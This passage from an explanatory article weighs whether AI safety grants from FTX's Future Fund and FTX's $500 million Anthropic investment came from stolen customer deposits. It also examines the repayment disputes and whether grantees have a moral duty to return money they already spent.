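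The lawyers did not publish a minimum amount for claims. The smallest charitable claim that White lists from November 2024 is for the $508,000 given to Manifold Markets, almost twice the Future Fund's average AI award. Many individual researchers and students received far less, so they probably got a letter at most.

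## Is it fair to say that AI safety was funded with stolen money?

Critics use the phrase for several different accusations. Some recent attacks on AI safety mention Bankman-Fried without claiming anything about customers' deposits. Some writers who do call the money stolen are referring to FTX's investment in Anthropic, not the grants.

### How critics use the claim

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks meant a $1 billion campaign by a network whose backers included Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried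 and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

In Roytburg's account, Sacks and Weiss-Blatt object to a few rich people having so much influence, and neither claims that the money belonged to FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried's share of the total is also small. The Future Fund's AI safety awards, estimated at $32 million, are about 3% of $1 billion, and Weiss-Blatt names Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor.

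In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, a September 2026 column for the conservative site HotAir, David Strom argues that Anthropic's leaders, the campaigners for AI regulation and the top figures at FTX all came out of effective altruism (Strom, 2026). He also writes that a funding round led by Bankman-Fried supplied much of Anthropic's original money. This claim is about who invested in Anthropic, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the money was Bankman-Fried's own.

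Other writers do allege theft. A book review for the legal site Lawfare, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Beck, 2026), describes the Anthropic stake as an investment "of stolen customer funds". Livewire Markets' *Jailed crypto kingpin SBF invested $500m in AI startup Anthropic* also attributes the $500 million to customers. Beck mentions the Future Fund's grants separately and does not call them stolen. The evidence about the grants is much weaker than the evidence about the stake, though a reader could easily apply the word "stolen" to both.

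### What grantees and staff knew

Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has done nothing wrong, but the bicycle is still stolen. Similarly, a grantee's ignorance is a good defense against an accusation of complicity, but it doesn't change where the money came from.

No public evidence suggests that an AI safety grantee knew about the fraud. Some grantees could have found it odd that their money came from North Dimension, a name with no obvious connection to the Future Fund. Any who had also wired dollars to FTX as customers might have recognised the name. But they would naturally have concluded that North Dimension handled FTX's payments, since large companies often pay through affiliates, and FTX could have given a tax reason for not using its American charity. The sender's name did not show whose deposits were in the account.

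The Future Fund's staff were better placed to ask questions, since they approved grants that FTX Group companies then paid. If they knew which companies were paying, they had reason to ask why. FTX's lawyers or executives might have assured them that the companies' accounts held only company money, and a grantmaker without legal training might reasonably have believed it. What the staff asked and were told is not public. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, they questioned the legitimacy of the money's source in their resignation statement. This is only weak evidence that they had been deceived, because staff who had ignored earlier doubts might have written the same thing after FTX collapsed.

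The most relevant investigation is the one that the law firm Mintz conducted for Effective Ventures into its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee of Effective Ventures knew of the fraud, according to *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023). This has some bearing on the Future Fund because Beckstead and MacAskill had both been Effective Ventures trustees.

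Outsiders cannot check the finding, because Effective Ventures withheld the details to protect confidences and legal privilege. The finding is also narrow, because a person can be unaware of a crime and still have ignored signs that a donor was reckless or dishonest. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of criminal activity was not the only concern. The investigation also did not cover the many grantees outside Effective Ventures.

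Some members of the community now think they should have looked harder at their funders. In a November 2026 discussion, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026), Nathan Young argued that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, should have set money aside to investigate Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Young accepted that this would have been awkward, but said the need for it was obvious "in hindsight".

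An investigation might have turned up warning signs, but it would not necessarily have found the missing deposits. FTX's investors had far more at stake than any grantee and still lost $1.7 billion, according to Judge Kaplan at sentencing (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A student with a $5,000 summer grant could not realistically have audited a cryptocurrency exchange. The criticism is fairer when aimed at large funders and at organisations that received millions.

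### Did the gifts harm customers?

Critics argue that every gift deepened the shortfall, regardless of whose money paid for it. By Easton's figures, FTX was billions of dollars short by June 2022, and a Washington Post article also concludes that by late that month it could not have repaid all its customers. A company in that position can later sell shares or buildings it bought to help repay customers, but it has nothing to sell after making a grant.

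The AI safety grants were a small part of the damage. The $32 million estimate is about 0.4% of the $8.7 billion that FTX.com owed customers at its bankruptcy, or roughly $27 for each of the 1.2 million users that FTX reported at its peak. These figures are good evidence against blaming the grants for the collapse, but they don't show that the grants were harmless, since stealing a small amount from each of a million people is still theft.

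Bankman-Fried said in his defence that FTX had enough assets to cover its debts. At trial he and his lawyers argued that it had suffered a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money faster than a company can sell what it owns. By this argument, FTX would have survived if Alameda's balance sheet had not leaked. Beck replies that the argument ignores what came before the run, when Bankman-Fried took customers' money and transferred it to Alameda.

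Even if FTX was solvent, the grants could still have come from customer deposits. A company may own billions of dollars' worth of shares and tokens and have no spare cash. If it then wires $400,000 to a charity, it may have only customers' deposits to draw on. Solvency would have made it easier to replace the money later and weakened some of the estate's clawback claims, but it would not have given FTX permission to use the deposits.

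On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. It held that his claim that he could have made customers whole did not matter, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. In a passage that Neumeister quotes, the judges wrote that he had used FTX as his "personal piggy bank", and listed real estate, political contributions and investments among the things he bought with customers' money. This supports calling the money stolen in general, but the passage does not mention charitable gifts or show how much of the money reached grantees.

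The estate has since promised most customers more than their accounts were worth in dollars on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. It began a fifth round of payments, worth $900 million, in July 2026. The estate could pay so much largely because cryptocurrencies and some of FTX's investments rose in value after the bankruptcy. Some people take the repayments as evidence that FTX was solvent all along, but those gains came too late to pay customers who tried to withdraw money in November 2022.

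At sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a "thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas", wins, and repays his victims from the winnings. Kaplan said such a thief does not deserve a shorter sentence (quoted in The Nation). The thief's victims have their money back, but they never agreed to the bet and would have borne the loss if he had lost it. FTX's customers also went without their savings for more than two years.

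Many customers think they were not fully repaid, because the bankruptcy court converted their cryptocurrency into dollars at prices from the date FTX filed for bankruptcy, valuing one bitcoin at $16,871. When the first payments went out in February 2025, small claimants received about 119% of their claims, so a customer who had held one bitcoin got roughly $20,000. The court counted this as full repayment, but a bitcoin then cost more than $90,000, so the customer could buy back less than a quarter of one.

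The petition-date rule values everyone's claim as of the same date, so that people who held dollars or different tokens can share one pool of assets. It would also have protected customers if prices had fallen. But it does not measure what a customer would have had without the fraud.

Customers are still suing over losses that the bankruptcy doesn't cover. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with a law firm, an auditor and a celebrity promoter. The lawyers would calculate each customer's loss as the price of the missing cryptocurrency on 14 May 2026 minus whatever the customer is recovering through the bankruptcy. A separate group of 21 people and companies says it lost more than $500 million. A grantee who says that everyone has been repaid is therefore relying on a measure of repayment that many victims reject.

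### Anthropic and the rest of the field

The Anthropic investment was more than 15 times the estimated total of the AI safety grants, and its effect on creditors was very different.

| | AI safety grants | Anthropic investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $20–32 million in awards | $500 million |
| What FTX got in return | nothing it could sell | shares, about 8% of the company |
| Evidence of customers' money | some FTX grants came from mixed accounts, but no total for customers' share | at least $384 million, by Easton's analysis |
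| What the estate recovered | part, through settlements | about $1.3 billion, by selling the shares in 2024 |

Easton's figure is good evidence that customers' money went into Anthropic, though it depends on his method of matching payments to recent deposits. The Washington Post article says instead that Bankman-Fried bought assets such as the Anthropic stake with borrowed money, and that Alameda later repaid the lenders from customers' deposits. On that account, customers paid for the shares indirectly.

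The estate sold the shares for about $800 million more than FTX had paid. That gain is at least 25 times the estimated total of the AI safety grants. After the collapse, some people argued that Anthropic had a moral duty to offer to buy the shares back. If the estate had accepted the original price, FTX's creditors would have lost the $800 million. The estate missed a larger gain by selling in 2024, since Livewire Markets later valued the stake at $15 billion.

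None of this supports a claim about AI safety as a whole. FTX supplied between 15% and 27% of the field's money in 2022, depending on what one counts, and the Future Fund operated for less than nine months. The field has grown a great deal since then. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the safety group Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant alone is larger than the estimated total of the Future Fund's AI safety awards.

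A more relevant question about the field's current funding is whether people can judge an industry's risks fairly while depending on its profits. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) names AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of money, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth invested in AI. The question is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with FTX's customers.

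Some critics go further and use FTX against the ideas behind AI safety. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried (Torres, 2026). Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist, argues in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that Bankman-Fried used the movement to justify a fraudulent business (Scharpf, 2026). David Morris blames the fraud on a belief that good ends justify the means, and makes the case at length in *Stealing the Future*, the book that Beck reviews. Beck doubts Morris has shown that effective altruism was the dominant influence, and thinks an addictive gambling personality may have mattered at least as much.

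This is a serious argument about effective altruism, but it would be just as strong if Bankman-Fried had given all the money to malaria charities. It also has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, which depends on evidence about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a similar point when he told Roytburg that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

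Money can still affect which ideas get attention. Weiss-Blatt calls the network she mapped "top down" and denies that it is a grassroots movement, while Adelstein considers it more fragmented. FTX paid for offices, a forum and dozens of researchers, so it probably helped some ideas spread, just as an honest donor's money would have.

### Should grantees return money they have already spent?

Several grantees returned money to settle legal claims, but whether they had a moral duty to do so is a separate question. The argument for returning it is that if Bankman-Fried took the money from customers, it was not his to give away. This is convincing when the grantee still has the money, because giving it back leaves the grantee roughly where it would have been without the grant. ARC, for example, had decided not to spend its $1.25 million.

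A grantee who has spent the money in good faith would have to repay it from other funds. Suppose a researcher received $20,000, paid $5,000 in tax and lived on $12,000 while doing the promised work. With $3,000 left, the researcher would need another $17,000 to repay the whole grant, plus any legal fees. Offering to repay voluntarily is also risky, because the estate could cite the offer as an admission that the grantee owed the full amount.

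The collapse had already hurt some grantees. Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a PhD programme at Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through, according to a news report preserved by Longterm Wiki. Asking someone like him to repay money he had already received would shift part of the customers' loss onto another person who did nothing wrong.

Organisations often still benefit from money they have spent. A grant may have paid for software, a trained team or a reputation that attracts other donors. An organisation that grew because of FTX's money can afford to share the loss more easily than a student can, and has a better reason to.

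The usual objection to returning the money is that the organisation would be repaying FTX's creditors with money that other donors gave for AI safety. Robinson explains that Effective Ventures dealt with this by using only money that had come from FTX or that donors had knowingly allocated to the settlement. The settlement still had a cost, because those donors could have spent their money on other work.

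Another objection is that returned money may go to investment firms that were never defrauded, because they bought many customers' bankruptcy claims at a discount. But customers chose to sell those claims, often because they needed cash quickly, and they could get a better price when buyers expected the estate to recover more. Refusing to pay the firms would make such claims harder to sell after the next fraud. This is a good reason to respect the estate's legal claims, but a weaker reason to give it more than the law requires.

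The Future Fund gave Austin Chen's company, Manifold, its seed funding, and he was also an FTX user harmed by the collapse. In Chen and Carol, he writes that he feels "a keen debt" to the Future Fund and also that "FTX did wrong". A grantee can be grateful to the people who chose the grants and still owe something to the customers, who had no say in them. If the grantee has spent the money, what it owes them depends largely on how much it can repay without ruining another innocent person.
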